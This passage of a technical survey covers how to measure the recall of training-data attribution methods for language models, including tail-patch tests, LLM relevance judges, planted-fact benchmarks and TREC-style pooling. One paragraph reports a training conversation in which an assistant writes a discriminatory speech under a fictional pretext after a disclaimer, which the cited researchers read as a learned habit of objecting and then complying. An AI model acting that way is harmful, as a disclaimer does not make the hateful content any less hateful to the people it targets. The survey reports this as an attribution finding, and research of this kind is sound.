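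The drawback is that the checkpoint already contains whatever the model learned from the document. If the document appeared only before the checkpoint, leaving it out of the remaining steps changes nothing. The auditor can instead add it to one of the runs, but then the test measures the effect of training on it once more. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends deciding what to measure before choosing an approximation, and cites evidence that influence functions can measure something other than the result of actually retraining the model.

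The tail-patch test continues training for only one step. Chang and colleagues devised it because they couldn't retrain their model for every query. They load the final checkpoint, take one training step on one retrieved example with the original training settings, and measure the change in the probability of the target text. To compare attribution methods, they average this change over each method's top ten examples and over all queries. An auditor judging individual examples would use each example's change instead of the average.

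Judging the 1,700 documents in the running example would take 1,700 training steps. By comparison, a single run training Li and colleagues' small language model on its full corpus took about 87,000 steps.

However, tail-patch may favour gradient methods. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, a step on example *z* changes the log probability of the query *q* by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(q)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

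when *L*(*q*) is the total loss on the target text. Apart from the factor η, this is the score that plain gradient similarity gives, so tail-patch comes close to judging attribution methods by the output of one of them. The match isn't exact, since real optimisers rescale the gradient. In Li and colleagues' test on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B, plain gradient similarity raised the target's probability less than LoGRA did (0.41 against 0.55 percent). LoGRA is an influence-function method that works with compressed gradients.

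Tail-patch also treats copies differently from leave-one-out retraining, which gives each of five interchangeable copies an effect of zero. A training step on any of the copies produces the same tail-patch score, which can be well above zero if the model is still unsure of the answer. If the model already gives the answer a probability near 1, every document scores close to zero, including the ones it learned the answer from.

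The auditor also needs to know how much an unrelated example would change the probability. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, took one step on the top *k* examples together and measured the size of the change, whether up or down. On a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, randomly chosen examples changed the probability of the target by 2 to 9 percent. On a model trained on a much smaller set of literary texts, they changed it by 43 to 54 percent, close to the 51 to 62 percent for examples chosen by TrackStar, so a change of 50 percent on that model is not strong evidence of influence. *STRIDE* (2026) includes this comparison in its score by subtracting the change in log probability that random examples cause.

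Thresholds don't carry over from one study to another either. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one step on the top *k* examples as a batch and records the change in log probability. Li and colleagues also use batches, of 8 examples for one model and 48 for another. They tuned the learning rates by hand because they couldn't reproduce the original training set-up. Researchers can use a batch score to compare methods, but not to tell which examples in the batch had the effect.

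Two checks support tail-patch as a way to compare methods. Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small model without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples from each method. For the four generated sentences they tested, removing the examples their own method chose raised the loss most, in line with its tail-patch scores. Li and colleagues found that methods with high tail-patch scores also predicted the outputs of retrained models well, except RepSim, which compares activations. Neither check compares tail-patch with retraining on individual examples, the comparison an auditor's verdicts depend on.

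### Reading the text

Judging whether a passage supports a fact doesn't require training a model. For the C4 corpus, Chang and colleagues used an existing entailment model, which scores how strongly one text implies another. They slid a three-sentence window along each passage, took the highest score, and marked the passage as supporting the fact if that score was at least 0.50. This method can miss evidence spread over distant sentences, and longer passages have more chances to pass by accident.

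Chang and colleagues then checked by hand 100 passages that the model had marked as supporting and 100 that it had marked as not supporting. They report 13 percent false positives and 11 percent false negatives. With samples this size, the true rates could plausibly be about 8 to 21 percent and 6 to 19 percent, respectively. Of the errors, 54 percent were borderline cases, where a passage suggested the fact without strictly implying it.

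The researchers sampled passages by the model's verdict, so the 13 percent is the share of "supporting" verdicts that were wrong, and the 11 percent is the share of "not supporting" verdicts that were wrong. Both rates depend on how common supporting passages are among those the model judges. In a random sample from the whole corpus, supporting passages are so rare that nearly all "not supporting" verdicts would be right, but a much larger share of "supporting" verdicts could be wrong. Those errors can badly distort an estimate of recall.

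People can't tell whether a passage influenced the model, however carefully they read it. Li and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how relevant each method's top result was to the query, from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). They did this for 1,000 queries to OLMo-3-7B and compared the ratings with tail-patch scores.

| | RepSim | LoGRA | LoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevance of the top result (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 | 3.04 |
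| Rise in the answer's probability under tail-patch (%) | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

RepSim's examples were rated more relevant than LoGRA's but raised the probability of the model's answer only about a quarter as much. LoRIF, Li and colleagues' own gradient method, did best on both measures. The comparison isn't quite fair to RepSim, because tail-patch, which measured the change in probability, is a gradient test and covered the top eight examples, while the relevance ratings covered only the first. Still, RepSim and LoGRA ranked in opposite orders on the two measures, so relevance can't simply be used as a measure of influence.

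An example from Li and colleagues shows what a person judging influence by relevance could miss. For many queries on sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse or a legal case about negligence, both gradient methods ranked the same training conversation first. In that conversation, a user asks for a discriminatory speech under a fictional pretext, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes it. RepSim didn't retrieve the conversation for these queries, and a person would probably call it irrelevant to them. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of voicing concern and then complying. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by retraining without the conversation.

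### The dispute over language models as judges

Researchers in document search have argued for several years about whether language models should judge relevance. Human judging is slow and expensive. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) says that judging for a typical part of TREC, an annual search evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

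Soboroff argues that judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same task, since both require predicting whether a document is relevant. If a language model were good enough to judge, people would use it as the search engine. When the model's judgments are treated as the correct answers, a search system is penalized for finding a relevant document that the model wrongly rejects, so no system can score better than the model. He also cites evidence that language models tend to accept irrelevant passages that contain words from the query.

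Inaccurate labels can penalize the best systems. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled documents as relevant at random, choosing from those that the competing systems had retrieved. The best systems then looked like the worst, because they had succeeded by finding documents that the others missed. Recall studies face the same risk, because a poor judge would mark down an attribution method that finds unusual influential documents.

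Defenders of language-model judges point out that the models' judgments agree well with people's. Soboroff himself quotes a study of a commercial search engine in which the model's labels were more accurate than those of outside labellers. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites work in which replacing human judgments with automatic ones left the ranking of search systems largely unchanged, with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or higher (1 means identical rankings). According to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), language models are often more self-consistent than human judges. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) says that language models given detailed instructions can match or exceed human accuracy, but notes that some researchers still oppose replacing human judges entirely.

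Agreement on rankings is a weaker defence when estimating recall than when comparing search engines, because a recall estimate needs the right number of documents, not just the right order of methods. There is also direct evidence of circularity. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a TREC 2024 system that scored consistently higher under fully automatic judging than under human judging, and warns about using the same language model to both rank and judge documents.

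Some researchers take a middle position. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends using language models to reduce human effort instead of replacing people, for example by choosing which systems people should evaluate in full. *LLMs as Assessors* would accept the model's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to people. This saves work but misses errors the model makes confidently, so people should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

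How well Soboroff's argument applies to attribution depends on the definition of "influential". It applies fairly directly to textual support, although whether a passage states a particular fact is a narrower question than whether it is relevant, and one that people can usually settle. Leave-one-out effects don't depend on anyone's opinion, since retraining can show that a judge was wrong. Using a language model to judge these effects is a problem because the text doesn't contain the answer.

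### Starting with the cheap test

It is practical to first run the low-compute test on every document, then run the retraining test on a random subsample of them to interpret the low-compute scores. This is a proposal, and the numbers below are invented.

The auditor runs tail-patch on all 1,700 documents from the two lists and on a few hundred random documents as controls. They then sort the 1,700 into three bands by score, draw 20 at random from each band, and retrain the model 60 times, leaving out a different one of the drawn documents each time.

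| Tail-patch score | Documents | Retrained without | Influential | Estimate for the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 20 | 18 | 180 |
| Middle | 500 | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| Low | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 230 influential documents, close to the true figure of 240. But finding no influential documents among 20 low-scoring ones is compatible with a rate as high as 14 percent, or about 140 documents in that band. To be confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would have to test about 300 of them by retraining. Testing only high-scoring documents would be worse, because it would reveal tail-patch's false alarms but none of its misses.

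If the effects that matter are at least as large as σ, the 60 verdicts take 976 runs: 16 for each document and 16 shared runs on the full data. If the effects are a tenth of σ, the verdicts take about 96,000 runs. Nobody could do that many for a large language model, so the auditor would have to calibrate on a smaller model or a fine-tuning stage, and assume that the relation between tail-patch and retraining carries over.

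The same order works for textual support. A language model scores every document, and people then read a random sample from each score band, including the documents the model rejected with the most confidence.

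## Measuring recall when the answers are known

Researchers can measure recall without testing thousands of documents if they plant the influential ones themselves. They do this by teaching a model invented facts, or by mixing marked harmful examples into harmless training data. They then know which examples an attribution method should find, so they can count the ones it misses.

### Teaching a model new facts

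*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts. Its method, "novel fact injection", starts with facts that a language model can't yet complete. The researchers turn those facts into training examples and fine-tune the model until it has learned them. The model's new knowledge should then come from the added examples, and the researchers know which example states which fact.

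For real facts, they used sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each annotated with the facts it contains. They masked one name at a time and trained the model to fill it in, which gave 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries. The average query had 83 marked supporting examples, though this counts a sentence once for each name masked in it. In the main comparison, they kept only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

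Akyürek and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this method. Knowing a fact is a matter of degree, since a model might already assign the right answer a 10 percent probability. A model can also infer one fact from another. For example, it could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. The annotations mostly miss such indirect support. The researchers therefore made a second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, by linking made-up entities such as "entity-3300" at random, so that no fact followed from another.

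Scoring every training example for every query would have taken too much compute, so they scored a small candidate set. It contained all the supporting examples, the top 100 results from BM25, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first correct result, averaged over queries. On real facts, BM25 scored 0.78 and the best attribution method scored 0.68.

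A small candidate set can raise a method's score but not lower it, because it keeps all the right answers and discards most of the wrong ones. BM25's score was the same as it would be on the full corpus, since the set included its top results. A method that loses to BM25 on the candidate set would therefore also lose on the full corpus, but a method that beats BM25 on the candidate set might not win on the full corpus.

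### Recall and hit rate

Many published figures labelled "Recall@k" are hit rates. Write *R*ᵢ for the top *k* results for query *i*, *S*ᵢ for its supporting examples, and *Q* for the number of queries. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}\{R_i \cap S_i \neq \emptyset\} \qquad\qquad \text{mean recall} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} \frac{|R_i \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

where the **1** stands for 1 if the list contains at least one supporting example and 0 if it contains none.

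Suppose each of 100 queries has ten supporting documents, and every method returns ten documents per query. One method finds exactly one supporting document for each query, so its hit rate is 100 percent and its recall is 10 percent. Another finds all ten for half of the queries and none for the rest, so its hit rate and recall are both 50 percent. The second method has half the hit rate of the first but finds five times as many supporting documents.

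FTRACE-Synth supplies a real example. TracIn, the gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 100 percent, so its first result was correct for every query and its hit rate was also 100 percent. Of its top ten results, 99.5 percent were correct. But its recall was only 8 percent, because ten results can't cover a much larger set. (Akyürek and colleagues list 62 supporting examples per query, which would put the recall at 16 percent. Their precision and recall figures together imply about 124, and they don't explain the difference.)

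Hit rates also rise with the number of supporting documents, even if the method gets no better at finding them. If each of *m* supporting documents independently has a chance *r* of reaching the list, the hit rate is

$$1 - (1-r)^m$$

If a method has a 10 percent chance (*r*) of finding each document that supports a fact, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one is 10 percent with one document, 65 percent with ten and over 99 percent with fifty. A benchmark with many documents per fact can therefore make a weak method look almost perfect.

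Chang and colleagues report a "Recall@10" of 49.6 percent for TrackStar, but this is a hit rate. If every fact in the Wikipedia data had exactly two supporting sentences, TrackStar's recall could be anywhere from 24.8 to 49.6 percent.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, also report a hit rate under the name Recall@10. They trained nine open models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of each, then asked the models short questions about them. A search succeeds if any valid version of the right article appears in the top ten, so the score doesn't measure the share of valid versions found. The strongest text-search baseline succeeded for 37.3 percent of questions on average, compared with 52.2 percent for a ranker they trained on known pairs of answers and sources. For plainly worded questions the figures were 55.7 and 77.2 percent, and for indirect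 ones 12.0 and 17.7 percent.

By contrast, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports actual recall for tracing facts, as one pair of results shows. LESS, a gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.991 and a Recall@50 of 0.491. If the second figure were a hit rate, about half of the queries would have no supporting example in the top fifty. Each of those queries could add at most 1/51 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, so the mean could not exceed about 0.50.

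Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting evidence, for instance changing Microsoft to Google, to stop methods from succeeding by matching words. The models learned a consistent but false version of each fact from the altered evidence. The table shows Recall@50 in percent.

| | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| RepSim (activations) | 37.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
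| Gradient dot product | 46.6 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Gradients scaled to equal length | 49.3 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| LESS | 50.0 | 57.3 | 49.1 |
| EK-FAC | 46.5 | 48.5 | not run |

With the larger Llama model, LESS nearly always ranked a supporting example first, but its top fifty contained only half of the supporting examples. The cut-off could explain some of the shortfall, since a list of fifty cannot include every supporting example for a query that has more than fifty.

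### Varying the number of documents per fact

Benchmarks like these differ in their models, corpora and queries, so it is hard to tell why a method does well on one and badly on another. Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to change one feature of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, training three models for each version of the data.

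In one task, the model learns functions that always return the same value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in formats such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files, each stating that a new function returns the same new value for every input. The queries have the form "The output of f(67) is". The researchers kept that phrase and all inputs from 1 to 100 out of the documents. In the other task, the model learns made-up sorting rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one queue and the rest to another. The queries for this task describe unfamiliar items, such as a valise, with combinations of properties that the model hasn't seen.

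Yu and colleagues measured Recall@N, where *N* is the number of documents that teach the fact. A method returns exactly *N* documents, so a perfect one can score 100 percent however large *N* is. At this cut-off, precision and recall are the same number. These are the percentages for the function task with 50 facts:

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 88 | 53 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
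| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 97 | 96 | 84 | 52 | 51 |
| EK-FAC | 70 | 74 | 67 | 37 | 45 |
| Gradient dot product | 1 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| BM25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

TRAK is an influence method that compresses each gradient by random projection before comparing it with others. At its usual 4,000 numbers per gradient, its recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the documents per fact rose from one to fifty. With about 30 times as many numbers, it still found half of the fifty documents. Much of the drop therefore came from compressing the gradients too far. The recall of EK-FAC, which doesn't compress gradients this way, fell less steeply.

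These falls may be due to how many times the model was trained on each document, as well as to the number of documents. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model was trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were fifty. It still answered every test question correctly with fifty documents per fact, so it had learned the facts.

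Distractors lowered recall more. For every real document, the researchers added a line such as "The output of g(12) is v", which copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but contains a different function's name. TRAK's recall dropped to about zero regardless of the number of documents, and EK-FAC's average fell from 59 to 6 percent. BM25 still averaged 96 percent, because only the right documents contain the right function's name. In the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 32 percent, while BM25 again scored 100.

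BM25 was the weakest method on two of Jiao and colleagues' three models, but the best in the standard comparison here. Its recall depends on how often the query's rare words appear in the supporting documents, which the benchmark's designer controls. A distractor may also influence the model. Training on the query's exact wording followed by the right answer could raise that answer's probability, and a method that ranked the distractor highly for this reason would lose recall even though it had measured influence correctly.

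### Correcting the loss and the average

The gradient methods missed so many documents largely because of how they turned token scores into a document score. Most of them use the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a token that the model predicts with probability *p*. Yu and colleagues compared it with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

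Cross-entropy scales a token's log-odds gradient by 1 − *p*, so a token with *p* = 0.99 keeps only a hundredth of that gradient, while a token with *p* = 0.2 keeps four fifths. In a document that the model has learned well, the word that states the fact is often one the model predicts confidently, so cross-entropy shrinks its gradient far more than the gradients of less predictable filler words. Averaging over a document of about 240 tokens then dilutes the fact's gradient further.

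The first correction is to use the log-odds gradient, and the second is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. In the test mentioned earlier, the two together raised the recall of gradient dot products from 1 to 100 percent. The log-odds gradient alone reached 35 percent, and token selection alone reached 30 percent. Averaged over all tasks, the combination improved six methods by between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (gradient dot product).

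The corrections also help with distractors. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging over the whole document gives it an advantage over a long document whose evidence is in a few places. With both corrections, EK-FAC's average recall in the distractor task rose from 6 to nearly 100 percent. In the sorting task it rose only from 19 to 55 percent, and several methods did better there when they kept more than ten tokens. Researchers can use the known answers to choose the best number of tokens, which an auditor working with natural data can't do.

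### Supporting examples and influential examples

All these scores measure how well a method finds supporting examples. To check whether the corrections also find influential ones, Yu and colleagues returned to FTRACE and chose 50 real facts with 11,522 marked supporting examples in total. They used each method to rank the full corpus of 1.56 million examples, then removed its 11,522 highest-ranked examples, divided evenly among the facts. They then retrained a small version of the model and measured how much less accurate it was on the 50 facts than models retrained on the full corpus.

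| Examples removed | Share of marked examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All marked supporting examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 |
| Gradient dot product, original | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, both corrections | 18% | 23 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, both corrections | 28% | 46 |

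The middle column shows each method's recall of the marked examples at this cut-off. The corrections improved both recall and the effect of removal for every gradient method. But BM25 had by far the highest recall and only a fairly small removal effect, so recall of marked examples was a poor guide to which method had found the influential examples. Removing every marked example lowered performance by only 9 points, so the model could evidently answer most of the queries from other text.

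Some of the larger drops in accuracy came from damage that wasn't specific to the chosen facts. Removing the examples chosen by the corrected EK-FAC also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by about 14 points, probably because some of those examples had taught the model a general pattern for answering.

Chang and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between TrackStar and BM25 when they searched Wikipedia sentences. The full comparison also includes a text-embedding method and the marked sentences themselves, and its last column gives the tail-patch results.

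| Sentences | Hit rate in the top ten ("Recall@10") | Rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.496 | 0.90 |
| BM25 | 0.773 | 0.41 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.794 | 0.31 |
| Marked supporting sentences | all correct | 0.52 |

Even the marked sentences raised the probability less than the sentences TrackStar retrieved. A method that returned only correct sentences would therefore score higher than TrackStar on support but lower on tail-patch, the measure of influence. Tail-patch probably favours gradient methods, but the retraining results, which don't rely on a gradient test, point the same way. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch between support and influence may be smaller for more capable models.

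### Small candidate sets

A method's score can depend heavily on the size of the candidate set, as Chang and colleagues found with TRAK. With 300 distractors per query, as in earlier work, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of the poor result to the loss TRAK used and to its failure to scale gradients to the same length, problems that the small test had not revealed.

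Suppose one unrelated sentence in a thousand outranks the supporting sentence. With 300 distractors, an average of 0.3 rank above the supporting sentence, and it comes first about 74 percent of the time. With 19.6 million sentences, about 19,600 rank above it. To reach the top ten there, a supporting sentence has to outrank all but about one unrelated sentence in two million. A test with a few hundred candidates can't distinguish a method that good from one that is a thousand times worse.

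The Controlled Attribution Benchmark has the same limitation, since in its main tests, methods ranked between 50 and 5,000 documents. A method could score a rounded 100 percent among 5,000 documents even if one in every 100,000 unrelated documents outranked the right ones. In a corpus the size of Chang and colleagues', that rate would place nearly 200 unrelated documents above the right ones.

Researchers can avoid some of this inflation by adding the planted documents to a large natural corpus and ranking the whole corpus. If that takes too much compute, they can report scores for candidate sets of several sizes, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, to show how quickly recall falls as the set grows. The distractors should include the top results of several different methods, because random documents are usually easy to reject. FTRACE's candidate set included the top results of BM25 but not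 those of the gradient methods being tested, so it may have left out the documents those methods were most likely to rank too high.

### Planting harmful examples

Invented facts have clear sources, but many audits examine a model's behaviour instead. Jiao and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods could find harmful training examples. They added between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations to 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and used other unsafe conversations as queries.

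Each ranking's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every cut-off. A score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one, and a random ranking would score less than 0.01. This measure avoids choosing a value of *k*, but it doesn't give the share of unsafe examples that an auditor would find by checking the top hundred.

Some methods did extremely well until the researchers added conversations in which the assistant safely refuses a harmful request, which look much like the unsafe conversations. On one set of 70 unsafe examples, gradients scaled to equal length scored a perfect 1.000 for Pythia-1B, but only 0.434 after 100 refusals were added to the harmless data. For Llama-3.1-8B, RepSim's average over three sets fell from 0.989 to 0.585. WildGuard, a text classifier, went from 0.827 to 0.817. Without the refusals,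 RepSim would have looked better than WildGuard.

The unsafe behaviour also had sources other than the unsafe examples. On one set of test prompts, Pythia-1B gave the most harmful grade of response 74 percent of the time after training on the mixture, and 62 percent after training on the harmless data alone. The planted examples had an effect as a group, but the model would have behaved badly without them, so some of the influential text must lie elsewhere, probably in its original training data. A score of 1.000 here means a method found all the planted examples, which may be only part of the influential set.

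### From planted data to natural data

FTRACE directly compares invented and real facts, using the same kind of model and the same candidate-set design. On invented facts, TracIn had a mean reciprocal rank of 1.00 and BM25 had 0.88. On real facts, TracIn scored 0.49 when it used checkpoints from fine-tuning, and BM25 scored 0.78. Gradient methods did better on the invented facts partly because the model had not learned them before fine-tuning. When a model already predicts a fact well at the start of fine-tuning, the gradients are small and carry little information for attribution.

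The corrected EK-FAC shows a similar gap. It found essentially all the supporting documents in the function task, but the 11,522 examples it picked in the FTRACE removal test included only 28 percent of the marked examples. The two tests used different models and measured recall slightly differently, so the gap isn't only due to the facts being real. It is still too large to expect recall near 100 percent in the function task to carry over to real facts.

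Planted documents also tend to state their facts much more directly than natural ones. Each document in the function task repeats one fact in several forms, while a web page may mention a fact once in passing. Most planted facts also appear during a short period of fine-tuning, often with many repetitions, whereas Chang and colleagues' model went through C4 only twice. Intensive training on a narrow dataset can also weaken a model's general abilities. In one version of the function task, Qwen3.5-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5 to 31.5 percent, and to 19.7 percent with distractors. Attribution methods might behave differently on a model that had kept its general abilities.

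When an attribution method is trained on known answers, its test results may also not carry over to other kinds of text. *DataDignity* trained its ranker on 80 percent of the articles and tested it on the other 20 percent. The test articles were new to the ranker, but they came from the same generators and had the same kinds of rewritten versions as the training articles. The results are therefore little evidence of how the ranker would perform on old forum posts or legal documents.

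An auditor could still use planted documents as a check. Suppose the auditor adds 100 documents about invented facts to the corpus of a million documents before training. For queries about those facts, Method A retrieves 80 of the 100 documents, a recall of 80 percent. Method A also found 200 influential documents for the natural query, so if the auditor assumed the same recall there, the auditor would estimate a total of 250. The true total is 400, and the method's real recall is 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but the auditor is likely to overestimate recall whenever the planted documents are easier to find than the natural ones.

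Varying the planted documents more would reduce the error. Some should state the fact directly and others only imply it, they should differ in length and style, and the number per fact should range from one to at least fifty. The auditor can then report recall separately for each kind of document. Low recall is more informative than high recall, because a method that misses most documents containing a distinctive invented name will probably miss many natural documents too.

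## Pooling the results of several attribution methods

An auditor can estimate recall without planting documents by running several attribution methods on a natural query, judging which of their top-ranked documents are influential, and treating those as if they were the full set of influential documents. Search researchers call this pooling. No published study appears to have used it to estimate the recall of an attribution method, so the procedure described here is a proposal.

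### How TREC builds a pool

TREC's organisers give many research groups the same documents and search topics, and each group's system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. For each topic, the organisers merge the top results from many lists, often the top 100, into one pool without duplicates. Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections* shows that they sort this pool by document number, so a judge can't tell from the order which system found a document or how highly it ranked. A judge then reads every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, although nobody has looked at them.

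The TREC-8 collection, from 1999, shows the scale of pooling. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022), it has 50 topics and about 525,000 documents, and the organisers pooled the top 100 results from 71 lists for each topic. A pool could have held 7,100 different documents, but the lists overlapped so much that the average was only 1,737. Across all topics, the judges made 86,830 judgments and found 4,728 relevant documents.

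### Building a pool of training documents

An auditor can follow the same steps with attribution methods in place of search systems. The auditor has to fix the definition of influence, its threshold and the unit of training data before anyone sees the lists. Every method should score the same units, with the same sign convention, and search the whole corpus.

The next choice is how far down each list to go. With a fixed depth, the pool is larger the more the methods disagree. Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012), in *Overview of EIREX 2010*, fixed the pool size instead when they built a small search collection with their students. They went down the lists of 12 search systems until each topic had at least 100 documents, which took a depth of 15 for one topic and 58 for another. Fixing the size makes sense for attribution too, since a single judgment may take many training runs and the auditor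 has to budget for them.

After merging the lists, the auditor shuffles the documents and hides which method returned each one. This is necessary when people or language models judge the text. It is also useful with retraining, because someone still decides how many random seeds to run and when to call a document "undecided", and that person could give a favoured method's documents more chances.

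Urbano and colleagues also added about ten documents from unrelated topics to each pool to catch careless judges. The judges marked a decoy "relevant" in only one of 326 judgments. An auditor could likewise add random documents from the corpus to the pool. If the judging test accepts 5 percent of them, it probably accepts at least 5 percent of the pool's non-influential documents, because those look more like influential ones.

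Finally, the auditor judges the whole pool. Judging more documents from whichever method has produced the most hits so far saves effort, but it can distort the result. Voorhees gives the example of a topic with 324 known relevant documents, where one system had 98 relevant documents in its top 100. A procedure that favoured productive systems took a third of its relevant documents from that system alone, leaving fewer from the others. She concludes that the set of relevant documents should be unbiased rather than as large as possible.

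Judging all 1,700 documents in the running example by retraining would take at least about 27,000 runs. For a large model, the auditor would instead use a test that needs less compute and check its results by retraining for a sample of the documents.

### Recall relative to the pool

Write *P* for the pool. A method's recall relative to the pool is the share of the pool's influential documents that the method retrieved. If its retrieved set *R* lies entirely inside the pool, and the judgments are correct, then

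$$\frac{|R \cap S|}{|P \cap S|} \;\geq\; \frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Recall relative to the pool is never below true recall, because the numerators are the same and the influential documents in the pool, *P* ∩ *S*, can't outnumber all the influential documents, *S*. For a method that found at least one influential document, the two recalls are equal only if the pool contains every influential document.

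In the million-document example, the pool holds 240 influential documents (200 from Method A plus 160 from Method B, minus the 120 that both found). Method A's recall relative to the pool is 200/240, or 83 percent, while its true recall is 50 percent. Method B's recall is 67 percent relative to the pool and 40 percent in truth.

Both figures are too high by the same factor, 400/240, so the comparison between the methods is still right. This is always true for a single query, however many influential documents the pool misses.

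Averages over several queries are less reliable, because some pools may be more complete than others. Suppose the pool for one query is complete, and the pool for another holds only a fifth of the influential documents. A method with a true recall of 60 percent on the first query and 10 percent on the second has a measured recall of 60 and 50 percent, an average of 55. Another method with a true recall of 40 and 16 percent has a measured recall of 40 and 80 percent, an average of 60. The second method looks better, although its true average is 28 percent and the first method's is 35.

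The bound also fails for a method that didn't contribute to the pool. Suppose a new method finds 100 influential documents, of which only 30 are in the pool. If the other 70 count as not influential, it scores 30/240, or 12.5 percent, when its true recall is 25 percent. In general, dividing a newcomer's score by its true recall gives

$$\frac{\text{share of the newcomer's finds that are in the pool}}{\text{share of all influential documents that are in the pool}}$$

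which is 0.3/0.6, or one half, in this case. A newcomer that resembles the contributors can still score too high, while one that finds unfamiliar documents scores too low.

As a quick check, *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010) calculates the share of a new system's top results that have already been judged. If the share is small, the auditor should judge the remaining documents or use a metric designed for unjudged ones.

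### What pools miss in document search

The best-known test of pooling is Zobel's *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). Zobel found that TREC's comparisons between systems were reliable but its recall figures were too high. According to Carterette and colleagues' summary of his results, pools could miss up to half of the relevant documents without seriously changing how the systems ranked.

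Voorhees and colleagues later repeated the test with newer systems. They pooled five new lists for the TREC-8 topics, three of them from neural search systems that didn't exist in 1999, with 52 old lists that the organisers had never judged. The pool contained 3,842 unjudged documents, and judges found 158 of them relevant. Adding these to the known relevant documents left the ranking of 134 systems almost unchanged (Kendall's tau was above 0.99). Rankings on single topics could change more. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, the judges found four more, and one neural system rose 53 places.

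TREC-8 probably held up well because people had improved some of the original lists by hand, for instance by rewriting queries or checking results. These manual lists were the only source of 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents, the neural systems and the unpooled automatic lists recovered fewer than 100 of them, yet the system rankings hardly changed, with a tau of at least 0.98. A pool can therefore be good enough for ranking methods but poor for measuring recall. If a pool lost 1,000 of the 4,728 relevant documents, the overall recall of a system that had found none of those 1,000 would look about a quarter higher than it was.

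An auditor can imitate the manual lists by searching the corpus by hand for other spellings, translations and related names. This should work well for finding textual support, but it can only suggest candidates for influence, which then need testing.

Pooling works less well on larger collections. In 2005, TREC's organisers pooled the top 55 results from 50 lists for a collection of about a million news articles. One system built its queries from documents judged relevant in an older collection, so it depended less on the topic's wording. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pools, including 405 relevant ones that no other group had contributed.

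Voorhees explains that pools miss such documents because systems tend to rank documents containing the topic's own words first, and a larger collection has more of them. If the pool depth stays constant, these documents fill the pool before other relevant documents can enter. The same could easily happen with attribution. In a corpus the size of C4, passages that repeat the query's wording, or near-copies of one page, could take up a method's whole top 1,000.

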